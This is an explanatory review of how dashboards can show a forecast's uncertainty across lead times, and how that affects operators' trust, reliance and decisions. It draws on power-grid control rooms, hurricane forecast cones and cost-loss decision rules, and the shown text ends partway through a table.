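# Showing forecast uncertainty over time on AI-supported operator dashboards: effects on trust and decisions

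## Forecasts, confidence and reliance: the terms needed

An operator dashboard is one or more screens on which the people who run a power grid, an aircraft, a hospital ward or an industrial plant monitor its state. Older dashboards show measurements and alarms. Many newer ones also show a model's forecast of how a variable is likely to change over the next minutes, hours or days, and some recommend an action. Every such forecast is uncertain, and for most quantities the uncertainty grows the further ahead the forecast goes. A designer can omit this uncertainty, show it as a number or draw it, and the choice may affect how much operators trust the forecast and what they do with it. Research on this comes from statistics, meteorology, psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with technical systems). Much of it involved members of the public reading weather forecasts, not professionals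 in control rooms.

### The operator's task

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) gives an inside account of control-room work at RTE, the French grid operator. Staff keep the flow of power on each line within bounds, fit planned outages around this and try to prevent blackouts. Their forecasts cover a few hours in five-minute steps. When they expect a problem, they mostly look for a remedy by hand, drawing on experience, and then check it in a simulation tool. Operators can quickly change how lines connect, but starting up production can take a few hours, so some remedies work only if operators begin them well before the problem arrives.

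An operator watches a variable, compares its forecast with a limit, and then acts, waits or checks. Checking may mean running a simulation, calling a colleague or holding off until the next forecast arrives. An AI assistant takes over part of this work. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes one that monitors the grid and, when it predicts that a line will exceed its thermal limit, searches for switching actions to relieve it. The assistant produces suggestions in under three seconds, and the operator evaluates them and confirms one. According to *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), operators of real grids anticipate most congestion and deal with it in advance, which makes the quality of the forecast, and the operator's reading of it, at least as important as a fast search for a remedy.

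### An invented example: one line, two lead times

In this invented example, a model forecasts that a power line will carry 94% of its limit both one hour and six hours from now. The model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points one hour ahead and 6 points six hours ahead.

Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, gives the usual formula for turning such figures into a range:

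forecast ± *z* × standard deviation of the forecast error

The multiplier *z* comes from the normal distribution. For a 90% range it is 1.645, which leaves 5% of outcomes above the range and 5% below it. One hour ahead the range is 94 ± 3.3, and six hours ahead it is 94 ± 9.9. The probability of passing the limit depends on how many standard deviations separate the forecast from the limit. The gap is 6 points in both cases, which is three standard deviations at one hour but only one at six hours.

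| Time ahead | Forecast | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Probability of passing 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 2 points | 90.7% to 97.3% | about 0.1% |
| 6 hours | 94% | 6 points | 84.1% to 103.9% | about 16% |

An operator who sees only "94%" both times has no reason to treat the two moments differently, even though an overload is very unlikely in one case and has roughly a one-in-six chance in the other. Whether a one-in-six chance is enough to act on depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting.

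These probabilities depend on the assumption that forecast errors follow a normal distribution. Chatfield advises forecasters to check that errors are at least roughly normal, because real errors can be lopsided or have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than the normal curve predicts. The smaller probability is more sensitive to this assumption. If the errors had the same standard deviations but followed a heavier-tailed curve (a Student *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom), the six-hour figure would fall from 16% to about 12%, while the one-hour figure would rise fivefold, to about 0.7%. A displayed probability of "0.1%" depends on how often rare errors occur, and the model's developers may have seen very few of them.

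### Describing a forecast

**Lead time** is the time between when a forecast is issued and the moment it is about. In the example, it is one hour or six hours. The **horizon** is the whole period that a forecast covers. Chatfield uses the two terms as synonyms, but both are needed to describe a chart, because a chart has one horizon and many lead times within it.

A **prediction interval** is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. Many writers, including Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021) in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, call this a confidence interval. Chatfield prefers to reserve that term for estimates of fixed but unknown quantities, such as the average loading of a line over past years. A future loading is not fixed when the model issues the forecast, so a probability statement about it is of a different kind.

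Intervals usually widen with lead time because the errors of each step accumulate. However, Chatfield describes a seasonal forecasting method whose intervals are wider near a seasonal peak, so a nearer peak can be less certain than a later trough. He also notes that 95% intervals for each of the next twelve months leave a 5% chance of a miss in any one month, but a much greater chance of at least one miss during the year. Similarly, the 16% for the power line refers only to its loading at hour six. The chance that it passes the limit at some moment during the six hours is higher, and cannot be calculated from the figures in the table alone.

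**Coverage** is the share of cases in which the outcome falls inside the stated interval. If a model issues a thousand six-hour forecasts with 90% intervals, about 900 outcomes should fall inside them. If the true standard deviation at six hours were 8 points instead of 6, only about 78% of outcomes would fall within the interval labelled 90%, and the real chance of an overload would be 23%. Chatfield reports that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow, as in this example.

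**Forecast calibration** is the broader idea of agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When forecasts are calibrated, events "declared to have probability p occur with relative frequency p" (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*). If a calibrated model gives a 16% chance of overload on many occasions, an overload should follow on about 16% of them. A single quiet afternoon after a 16% forecast doesn't show whether the model is calibrated.

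Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. **Sharpness** is how narrow a forecast's intervals are. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) note that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. They illustrate the difference by simulating a quantity whose mean changes each time. An ideal forecaster knows the current mean and issues a distribution with a variance of 1. A "climatological" forecaster ignores current conditions and always issues the same distribution, with a variance of 2. Both pass the standard check of calibration over 10,000 trials, but the climatological intervals are about 40% wider. On a dashboard, the climatological band would have the right coverage but give operators no information about current conditions. Gneiting et al. recommend making forecasts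 as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

Sharpness, too, depends on lead time. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of forecast probabilities for heavy rain at 399 stations, measures sharpness by how much the probabilities vary. It finds that sharpness declined with lead time in forecasts issued at noon. A display that shows equally sharp forecasts at every lead time is therefore worth checking.

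### Sources of uncertainty, and two meanings of "confidence"

A forecast interval can combine two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the world, such as clouds passing over solar panels or thousands of households switching on their ovens at slightly different times. Bhatt and colleagues describe it as irreducible in the sense that more data of the same kind will not shrink it, although a better source of data may, as when a clinic switches to a more reliable test. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limitations of the model, which may have been trained on too few examples of a given situation or have the wrong form. For example, a grid model trained on data from only one heatwave has high epistemic uncertainty during the second, and data from more heatwaves would reduce it.

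The distinction matters to an operator because many displayed intervals include only one of the two. According to Bhatt and colleagues, most machine-learning models allow for noise in the data, but few express epistemic uncertainty. A common way to estimate it is from the spread of an **ensemble**, a set of forecasts made from varied starting conditions or models. Where the forecasts disagree, the training data probably contained little relevant information. Without such an estimate, an interval can stay narrow in unfamiliar conditions, when the operator most needs a warning.

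The term "confidence" is also ambiguous. Suppose the assistant recommends rerouting power away from the line and shows "confidence 80%" beside the recommendation. The 80% might be the probability that rerouting will keep the line below its limit, the probability that rerouting is the best available action, or only a score the software uses to rank its options. None of these follows from the 16% chance of overload, and an operator who reads 80% as that chance overestimates it fivefold. A recommendation can be firm when the forecast is uncertain, if the remedy is inexpensive and dependable, or weak when an overload is nearly certain, if every remedy has drawbacks.

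### Trust and reliance

**Trust** is a user's attitude towards a system. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define it as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. **Reliance** is the behaviour of following the system's output when making decisions. Lee and See connect the two through a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

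Researchers still define trust in different ways. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, distinguishes trust from reliance but describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability. Lee and See would class that willingness as an intention, and they argue against defining trust as an intention because workload and self-confidence also affect intentions and actions. Their point matters in a control room, where workload and self-confidence vary within a single shift.

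**Trust calibration** is the match between a user's trust and what the system can do. It differs from forecast calibration, which is a property of the model's probabilities and doesn't depend on the user. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See link overtrust to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours. They link distrust to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers.

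They add that trust can be right on average and still too coarse. Trust has poor *resolution* when a large difference in capability produces little difference in trust, as when an operator trusts the one-hour and six-hour loading forecasts equally. *Temporal specificity* is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, for instance by dropping when a storm makes the forecasts worse. Showing uncertainty along a time horizon could in principle help with both, which is a more precise aim than raising trust.

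**Appropriate reliance** means following the system when that improves the expected outcome and not otherwise. Experimenters usually work with a simpler version. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 studies that measured it and report the common definitions: a user who accepts incorrect advice over-relies, and one who rejects correct advice under-relies. Most of the studies asked for a decision before the advice and another after it. This is useful, because an operator who already meant to reroute power, and whom the system then advises to reroute power, has not shown any reliance at all. Only disagreement is informative, and one of the schemes in the review counts only those cases:

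| Operator's first decision | System's advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

The scheme suits tasks with a right answer that the experimenter can look up, but it fits forecasts badly. Suppose the assistant advises starting a generator whenever a line has a 16% chance of overload, and the operator always agrees. On about 84 of 100 occasions the line would have stayed below its limit anyway, so scoring by outcomes alone would record 84 cases of over-reliance. Yet if an overload costs far more than starting a generator, the operator was right to agree all 100 times. The definition therefore refers to the *expected* outcome.

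**Automation bias** is a form of inappropriate reliance in which users, according to *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, defer to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss had 41 undergraduates look for a target in simulated radar images shown for one second each, with an aid that displayed 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that a target was there. When the images were poor, the students reported a target in 41% of target-free trials at 25% confidence and in 81% at 75% confidence, compared with 57% without the aid. Spain and Bliss liken this to automation bias. But a target was present in 75% of the trials marked 75%, so leaning towards "yes" was partly sensible, because it produces more correct answers as well as more false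 alarms. To tell bias from sensible use, one needs to know what the best possible user would have done with the same information.

### Why a trust score cannot stand in for a decision

Questionnaires are easy to administer, and many studies of displays report that users trusted one version more than another. That result does not show that their decisions differed. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the studies that had measured both trust and dependence, its word for reliance. Across people the correlation was on average quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

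There are good reasons for the gap between trust and use. An operator may trust an assistant but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves, as Lee and See note. Another may distrust it but have to use it because nothing else on the desk gives a forecast. According to *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), task difficulty and earlier experience with the system also contribute to the gap.

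Even with a strong correlation, a questionnaire score would be too coarse to explain individual decisions. A questionnaire typically yields one score for the whole system, whereas an operator decides case by case. Someone who gives the line forecast four points out of five may be right to wait when the chance of overload is 0.1% and right to act when it is 16%, yet the score is the same in both cases. A higher score is also not good in itself, because a display that raises trust makes things worse if its intervals are too narrow.

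The behavioural studies are also limited by their choice of participants. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers (people paid small sums to do tasks online). About half of the 22 acknowledged this limitation.

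## Ways to show uncertainty along a time horizon

Forecasting models give a dashboard either a probability distribution for each lead time, like the normal curves in the power-line example, or a set of complete paths, each showing a possible course of the loading over the next six hours. Software can turn paths into distributions by sorting the values at each hour, but it cannot recover the paths from the distributions, because hourly distributions do not record which value at hour three belongs with which value at hour four. Some displays keep the paths and others discard them, which affects what an operator can learn from each.

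### Interval bands and fan charts

Designers often show forecast uncertainty as a shaded band on a line chart, according to *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions* (Karagappa, Kaur Betz and colleagues, 2024). The software plots the lower and upper ends of a prediction interval at each lead time and joins each set into a line across the chart. For the power line, the 90% band is three times as wide at six hours as at one hour. An operator can see the central forecast, how fast the uncertainty grows and when the band first reaches the limit.

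That moment depends heavily on which interval the designer chose. At six hours the options look like this:

| Stated probability of the band | Range at six hours | Position of the upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% to 98.0% | 2.0 points below the limit |
| Two-thirds | 88.2% to 99.8% | 0.2 points below |
| 80% | 86.3% to 101.7% | 1.7 points above |
| 90% | 84.1% to 103.9% | 3.9 points above |
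| 95% | 82.2% to 105.8% | 5.8 points above |

All five bands show the same forecast and the same 16% chance of an overload. If forecast errors are normally distributed, only bands above about 68% cross the limit. An operator who starts a generator whenever the band touches the limit would therefore act or wait depending on the band level set for the chart. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) cites earlier work in which participants in a mock grid shut-off task decided more cautiously with a 95% band than with a 50% band.

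The edge of a band is a risk threshold. A 90% band leaves 5% of outcomes above it, and a 50% band leaves 25%, so someone who wants to act at a 10% risk of overload needs the upper edge of an 80% band. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, object to single intervals because risk tolerance varies between people and, for the same person, between occasions.

The band also needs a label. Bhatt and colleagues point out that error bars have been used for several different statistics, so an unlabelled one is ambiguous. If the dashboard shows "94 ± 6", the 6 could be one standard deviation, which makes a 68% interval, or half the width of a 90% interval, which would imply a much more exact forecast. Even a labelled band doesn't show that values near its centre are more likely than values near its edge.

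A fan chart addresses this by nesting several intervals, usually with the darkest shade in the middle. For the power line, it might combine the 50%, 80% and 95% bands. At six hours, the limit lies between the upper edges of the 50% and 80% bands, so an operator who knows that half of the outcomes outside each band fall below it can work out that the chance of an overload is between 10% and 25%. Operators must also learn what the shades mean, as Bhatt and colleagues note, and the edges of the outermost band can still look like boundaries even though 5% of outcomes lie outside them.

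Designers can draw the same statistics in different ways. Karagappa and colleagues compared a plain band with overlapping bands, a band whose colour fades outwards, columns of circles that shrink away from the centre, and markers of varying colour strength.

### Ensemble lines

An ensemble chart, or spaghetti plot, shows one line for each forecast path. If a model produces 200 paths and 32 are above the limit six hours ahead, the estimated chance of an overload then is 16%. However, users rarely count the lines and mostly judge uncertainty by how close together the lines are.

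Plotting individual forecast paths keeps information about timing that a band loses. Suppose evening demand will push a power line to 105% of its limit for half an hour, but nobody knows exactly when. A model issues twelve paths, each with its peak in a different half-hour. At any moment only one path in twelve, or about 8%, is above the limit. An 80% band, which leaves 10% of values above its upper edge, therefore never touches the limit, although every path crosses it. An operator could see from the paths that an overload is coming at an unknown time, but the band would show no sign of it.

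The drawback of spaghetti plots is clutter, and Bhatt and colleagues add that they may draw attention to individual lines and away from the range the lines cover. *Striking a Balance* (2024) studies how to condense many forecasts, using real collections of 24 to 44 forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. It arranges the options on a scale: all the lines, a selection of lines, merged trajectories, a distribution at each time point, and a single interval band. To select lines, an algorithm groups the forecasts into eight clusters by their values at the end of the horizon, and the chart shows one forecast from each cluster.

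Grouping similar forecasts and drawing one line per cluster keeps outliers visible, but the lines no longer represent equal numbers of forecasts. If one forecast in 40 ends far above the rest, it forms its own cluster and becomes one of eight lines on the chart. It then makes up 12.5% of the lines instead of 2.5%, so an operator can no longer estimate a probability by counting lines. Even when all 40 lines are shown, counting works only if the ensemble is calibrated, and models trained on similar data may all miss the same overload.

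### Quantile dotplots and animated outcomes

Kay and colleagues introduced the quantile dotplot to show bus arrival times on a phone. *A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics* (2025) describes dividing a distribution into evenly spaced quantile intervals and representing each with a dot. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance. Dots with similar values stack, so the stacks are tallest where outcomes are most likely.

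For the power line at six hours, placing each of the 20 dots at the middle quantile of its interval gives values from 82.2% to 105.8%. The four highest are 99.6%, 100.9%, 102.6% and 105.8%, so three of the 20 dots lie beyond the limit. This gives a 15% chance of overload, close to the exact 16%. The operator can then apply a personal threshold by counting dots. *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, from the charting library Vega, explains this with a traveller who is willing to miss a bus 2 times in 20. The traveller counts two dots from the left and reads off when to be at the stop. Similarly, an operator willing to accept an overload 2 times in 20 would act on seeing three dots beyond the limit, while one willing to accept 4 in 20 would wait.

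A 20-dot plot shows probability coarsely. In the plot for one hour ahead, no dots lie beyond the limit, and none would for any chance below 2.5%. A plot with 100 dots would have 16 beyond the limit at six hours but still none at one hour, where the chance is about 0.1%. *Croissant Charts* (2026) acknowledges that 20-dot plots lose resolution, but cites earlier studies suggesting that they are more effective than 100-dot plots. Each plot also covers only one lead time, so showing how uncertainty grows would require a row of plots or a control that lets the operator select the hour.

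Animation can show a whole horizon at once. In a hypothetical outcome plot, each frame shows one possible outcome, which for a time series is one complete path. The display needs no shading or stacked marks, but the operator has to watch for some time and remember earlier frames. About one frame in six would show the power line above its limit at hour six. At two frames per second, 100 frames take 50 seconds, and even if the operator counted perfectly, the resulting estimate would have a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. For the overload one hour ahead, seven out of eight 100-frame viewings would show no crossing. Kay and colleagues rejected animation for their phone display because travellers decide at a glance, and operators with several screens to watch are in a similar position.

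### The chance of passing a limit, plotted against time

If the operator's decision depends on a limit, the software can calculate the share of the distribution above that limit at each lead time and plot only this. Assume that the power line's standard deviation grows evenly from 2 points at one hour to 6 points at six hours, while the forecast stays at 94%:

| Hours ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
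|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Chance of being above the limit | 0.1% | 1.6% | 4.8% | 8.6% | 12.4% | 15.9% |

A curve can show the probability that loading will exceed its limit at each point in the forecast, so the operator doesn't have to infer that probability from the position of a band. However, a loading of 100.1% counts the same as one of 120%, and the software must recalculate the curve whenever the limit changes.

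The label must also specify whether the curve shows the chance of being over the limit *at* each hour, as above, or at *some* hourly reading up to then. The chance of at least one reading over the limit by hour six is 16%, the same as at hour six alone, if the errors rise and fall together perfectly, but 37% if they are independent from one hour to the next. If a model issues paths, this cumulative chance is the share of paths that cross the limit at any point up to that hour. *NHC Tropical Cyclone Graphical Product Descriptions* describes how the US National Hurricane Center maps the cumulative chance that winds will reach a given speed at some time within the next 12 hours, 24 hours and so on up to 120 hours.

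The same information can also show *when* the risk reaches a chosen level. The Center has found that many decision makers inferred the arrival time of tropical-storm-force winds from its forecasts without allowing for uncertainty, which could leave communities too little time to prepare. It now publishes two arrival times for each place. The first, for people with a low tolerance for risk, is the time before which the winds have at most a 10% chance of starting. The second is the time that the winds are equally likely to arrive before or after.

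A version for the power line would show the 10% time between the third and fifth hour, depending on how the hourly errors are linked. It would show no 50% time within the horizon. Starting up production can take a few hours, so the 10% time is easy to compare with the time a remedy needs.

### Numbers, words and the system's own confidence

A numerical range, such as "84% to 104% at 18:00 (90% range)", is exact and takes up little space, but it covers only one moment and doesn't show the shape of the distribution. The choice of interval matters here too, as Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) found in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, where the results with text depended on which probability interval it gave.

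Colour coding a forecast range can discard part of it. The National Hurricane Center publishes storm-surge forecasts as ranges of water height but colours the map by the highest value, so 2–4 feet, 3–5 feet and 3–6 feet all appear yellow in its example. Its map of potential flooding instead shows a single reasonable worst-case figure for each place, the water level with a 10% chance of being exceeded. For the power line at six hours, the equivalent figure is 101.7%, which would alert the operator but not show the most likely value.

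Words like "low" don't show the range of probabilities they cover. The National Hurricane Center labels the chance that a storm will form as low below 40%, medium from 40% to 60% and high above 60%. Under that scheme, a 16% chance of overload would be "low", and so would a 1% chance. The thresholds can differ even between the Center's own documents, as its update for the season described "low" as less than 30% (National Hurricane Center, 2026). Readers also interpret the words in their own ways. In a study reported by Bhatt and colleagues, people took "very likely" in climate reports to mean around 60%, when the intended meaning was more than 90%. Bhatt and colleagues recommend giving the word and the number together where possible.

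Unlike all of these, a confidence trend line plots the system's confidence in its own recommendation, not the forecast variable. Each time the assistant updates its recommendation, the software adds the new confidence score to the line. The operator might see that confidence in rerouting power has fallen from 92% to 80% over the past half hour, which the current score alone would not show. The line does not show why confidence fell. The weather may have become harder to predict, a sensor may have failed, or a second remedy may have become almost as good as the first. The horizontal axis shows when past recommendations were issued, so extending the line to the right does not give the confidence at longer lead times. A cockpit experiment described later tested this kind of display.

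| Form | What the operator can read off | What it hides | The power line at six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval band | Central forecast, growth of uncertainty, when the band meets the limit | Probabilities inside the band; individual paths | 90% band from 84% to 104% |
| Fan chart | The same, plus a rough chance of passing the limit | Individual paths | Limit lies between the edges of the 50% and 80% bands |
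| Ensemble lines | Shape and timing of possible events | Exact probabilities, when lines overlap | 32 of 200 lines above the limit |
| Quantile dotplot | A probability, by counting | Other lead times; very small chances | 3 of 20 dots beyond the limit |
| Animated outcomes | Whole paths, one at a time | Rare outcomes, unless the operator watches for long | About 1 frame in 6 above the limit |
| Chance of passing the limit | When the risk becomes large enough to act on | By how much the loading exceeds the limit | 16% |
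| Numbers or words | One range or category | Shape; the thresholds behind the words | "84% to 104%" or "low" |
| Confidence trend | Whether the system's score is rising or falling | The loading; the reason for the change | "80%, down from 92%" |

### How the hurricane forecast cone works

The hurricane forecast cone is a familiar public example of a band that widens with lead time. According to the disaster-risk site PreventionWeb, US hurricane maps showed the forecast track as a single line before the cone appeared in 2002, and experts urged people not to focus on the line.

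The current construction is in the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*. Forecasters predict where the centre of the storm will be at eight lead times. Around each position goes an invisible circle, large enough to contain two-thirds of the Center's own forecast errors at that lead time over the past five years. The cone is the area that the circles sweep out along the track. The radii for 2026, in nautical miles, are:

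| Hours ahead | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 | 72 | 96 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | 25 | 39 | 49 | 62 | 77 | 95 | 134 | 200 |
| Eastern and central North Pacific | 25 | 37 | 48 | 56 | 66 | 78 | 106 | 138 |

These circles are sized so that the storm's centre should fall outside any one of them about a third of the time. If the power-line dashboard followed the same two-thirds convention, the top of its band at six hours would be 99.8%, just below the limit, and an operator might conclude that no overload was expected.

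The radii of the cone's circles come from past forecast errors, so in a given year every storm in a basin gets the same circles, even one whose track is unusually hard to predict. The National Hurricane Center announced that the Atlantic cone would be about 4–8% smaller in 2026 than in 2025. The reduction reflects a change in the error record, not how dangerous the year's storms are.

The cone also covers only the path of the storm's centre. Its width does not represent the storm's size, and damaging winds can extend well beyond its edge. It shows timing poorly too. The National Hurricane Center's 2024 definition estimates that a storm's whole five-day path stays inside the cone roughly 60–70% of the time, but this measure ignores most timing errors. A storm that moves in the expected direction but much more slowly than forecast stays inside the cone even though it is far from its predicted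 position.

Under the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-27* (2026), the official graphic changed on or about 15 May 2026 to a version that shows inland as well as coastal US watches and warnings. This version uses a single shading for all five days.

Alongside it, the National Hurricane Center is issuing an experimental cone built from ellipses. One axis of each ellipse represents errors in the storm's speed along the track, and the other represents errors to the left or right of it. The ellipses use the 90th percentile of past errors, and the Center expects each to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. That figure depends on how the Center combines the two kinds of error, which the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-22* (2026) does not specify. If the Center took the 90th percentile of each separately, and the errors were independent and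 normal, an ellipse would contain only about 74% of the centres. The statement invites comments on the design until 30 November 2026.

### Showing what the interval omits

An interval reflects only the errors its builder measured or modelled, and users may want to know about the rest. Karagappa and colleagues asked 31 people from local health authorities, medicine and neuroscience to estimate probabilities from forecast charts. In about a third of the tasks, participants said they lacked information they needed. Some needed to know how the interval related to likelihood, and others wanted to know which model and parameters the forecast used.

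**Age of the forecast.** The simplest way to show a forecast's age is to print when it was issued and when the next update is due. The National Hurricane Center normally updates its storm graphics every six hours at fixed times, and issues special updates after significant changes. It warns that the text of its outlook for new storms may be a few minutes newer than the map.

The width of the interval should also depend on the forecast's age. Suppose the model issued its power-line forecast at 12:00 and has not updated it by 15:00. The loading at 16:00 is now one hour away, but its forecast has a lead time of four hours. The correct 90% interval is therefore 94 ± 7.2 points, and the chance of overload is about 9%. Software that sets the width by the time from the present would instead show 94 ± 3.3, which implies a 0.1% chance.

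**Missing input data.** When Kay and colleagues surveyed 172 users of a bus-tracking app, one complained that "My bus is perpetually 9 minutes away", until the app finally showed "no information". A stopped data feed could produce this pattern, though the complaint does not identify the cause. In a control room, software might keep using a wind farm's last reading after the connection fails, and the forecast would look as current as before. A designer could list the out-of-date inputs, or hatch the part of the uncertainty band that depends on them. A more informative option is to widen the band based on the size of past errors when the same input was missing, if there are enough such cases to measure.

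Forecasters can add a **qualitative confidence rating** when they have reasons for doubt that they cannot quantify, such as poor monitoring in a region or a factor missing from the model. Fygenson and colleagues tested ways of adding a rating of low, medium or high confidence to a 50% band built from 200 simulated wind-speed forecasts. They either put the rating below the chart, as text with or without a symbol, or showed it in the band itself through colour, transparency or a blurred outline.

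Each way of showing the confidence rating can interfere with something else on the chart. Blurring the band makes it look wider, so readers can mistake a low rating for a wider interval. Keeping the band sharp and surrounding it with a grey "fog" of constant width is meant to avoid this. Traffic-light colours suggest danger as well as uncertainty, and on a grid display red may already mean an overload. Nobody has established how far a "low" rating should change a decision. Fygenson and colleagues leave that question open, so an operator who sees a 16% chance of overload and "low confidence" has no rule for combining the two.

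**Past forecasts against outcomes.** The National Hurricane Center (2026) publishes the distributions of its track errors and a database of past errors, so anyone can check the errors behind its forecast cone. A dashboard can similarly plot recent measurements with the forecasts the model made for the same moments. These forecasts all need the same lead time as the forecast the operator is using. If the chart shows only one-hour forecasts, they will follow the measurements closely and make a six-hour forecast look more accurate than it is. The chart also needs enough cases, because even a correct 90% band would miss four or more outcomes in about 13% of samples of 20 independent forecasts.

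**Successive forecasts of one event.** Among the things that bus users most wanted to know, Kay and colleagues found, was the chance that a predicted arrival time would change unexpectedly. A chart can fix the event and put the time of issue on the horizontal axis. For the power line's loading at 18:00, it might contain these forecasts:

| Issued at | Lead time | Forecast | 90% interval | Chance of being above the limit |
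|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 6 hours | 94% | 84.1% to 103.9% | 16% |
| 13:00 | 5 hours | 97% | 88.4% to 105.6% | 28% |
| 14:00 | 4 hours | 99% | 91.8% to 106.2% | 41% |

Forecast inconsistency of this size can occur even when the model works properly. If each forecast uses all the available information, the variance of a revision equals the reduction in error variance. Between 12:00 and 13:00, this reduction is 6² − 5.2², or about 9, so revisions have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points and a rise from 94% to 97% is ordinary. Under the same assumption, two rises in a row do not make a third more likely. The operator should respond to the 41% chance at 14:00 rather than assume the forecast will keep rising.

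## Decision theory: when confidence information should change an action

An operator who sees the chance of an overload rise from 16% to 41% in two hours still has to decide what probability justifies acting. That threshold depends on the cost of a remedy and the loss it would prevent, neither of which is in the forecast.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists study such choices with the cost-loss model, which Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, credit to a 1969 paper by Murphy. A user faces an event with probability *p*. Protecting against it costs *C*, whether or not the event happens, and prevents a loss of *L*. Over many occasions, protecting costs *C* each time, while doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper when

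*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose an overload of the power line would cause a loss of 100 units and rerouting power would cause a loss of 10. The threshold for rerouting is a 10% chance of an overload. Six hours ahead, the chance is 15.9%, so doing nothing causes an average loss of 15.9 and the operator should reroute. If the chance were 0.1%, as in the one-hour forecast, the average loss from doing nothing would be only 0.1.

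Suppose a second operator watches an identical line with the same calibrated forecast, but can only prevent an overload by starting a generator, which costs 30. This operator's threshold is 30%, so the right choice at 15.9% is to wait. The two operators act differently although both have read the forecast correctly. An alarm with a fixed threshold of 20% would be set too high for the first operator and too low for the second.

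The rule makes several assumptions:

- The probability is calibrated. If the true chance were 23% instead of 16%, as with the overconfident model described earlier, an operator with a threshold of 20% would wait when acting was better. One with a threshold of 10% would act either way.
- The remedy always works. If rerouting prevents only half of overloads, the threshold doubles to 20%.
- Every overload costs the same, however large it is.
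- The user wants the lowest average cost. Someone who could not survive a single large loss should count it as more than its price.

An alarm set at *C*/*L* can also fail because people stop responding to it. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adapts the model to users who tire of false alarms. Its equations include a compliance rate, the share of warnings that users act on. Suppose *C*/*L* is 10% and, as the paper assumes for simplicity, all forecast probabilities are equally common. With full compliance, warning at 10% leads to an average cost of 9.5 for every 100 units of potential loss, compared with 11.5 when warning at 30%. But 45% of the warnings are false alarms at the lower threshold, compared with 35% at the higher one. If the extra false alarms reduced compliance at the lower threshold from 100% to 90%, its cost would rise to about 13.6, more than that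 of the higher threshold.

### Acting now or waiting for the next forecast

The basic rule compares acting now with never acting, but operators can often act later. Murphy and Ye (1990) added this option in *Optimal decision making and the value of information*. As the event approaches, forecasts improve but protection becomes more expensive, so the user must decide whether and when to act.

For the power line, assume again that an overload costs 100 and that acting six hours ahead costs 10. One hour ahead, a near-perfect update will show whether the overload is coming, and the operator can still prevent it, but at a higher cost. An operator who waits pays for late action only on the 15.9% of occasions when it is needed. If late action costs 40, waiting costs about 6.4 on average (0.159 × 40), which is less than acting early. If late action costs 80, waiting costs about 12.7, and acting early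 is better. The two options cost the same when late action costs about 63.

In both cases the chance of an overload is above the 10% threshold, so an operator applying the basic rule at six hours would act immediately. With late action at 40 units, acting immediately would waste 3.6 units on average.

The line's actual one-hour forecast is less than perfect, since its errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Jewson and colleagues derive the cost of waiting for such an update:

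(chance of acting later × late cost) + (chance of not acting later × remaining chance of the event × *L*)

At one hour, the operator will apply the basic rule with the late cost. If that cost is 40, the operator will act when the chance of an overload exceeds 40%, which requires a forecast of at least 99.5%. By the rule for revisions given earlier, the change in the forecast by then has a variance of 6² − 2² = 32, or a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. This gives a 16.6% probability that the operator will act later. In the other 83.4% of cases, the remaining chance of an overload averages 3.6%. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 6.6 for late remedies plus 3.0 for overloads that the operator did not prevent, or 9.6 in total.

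| Cost of late action | Acting six hours ahead | Waiting for a perfect update | Waiting for the line's one-hour forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
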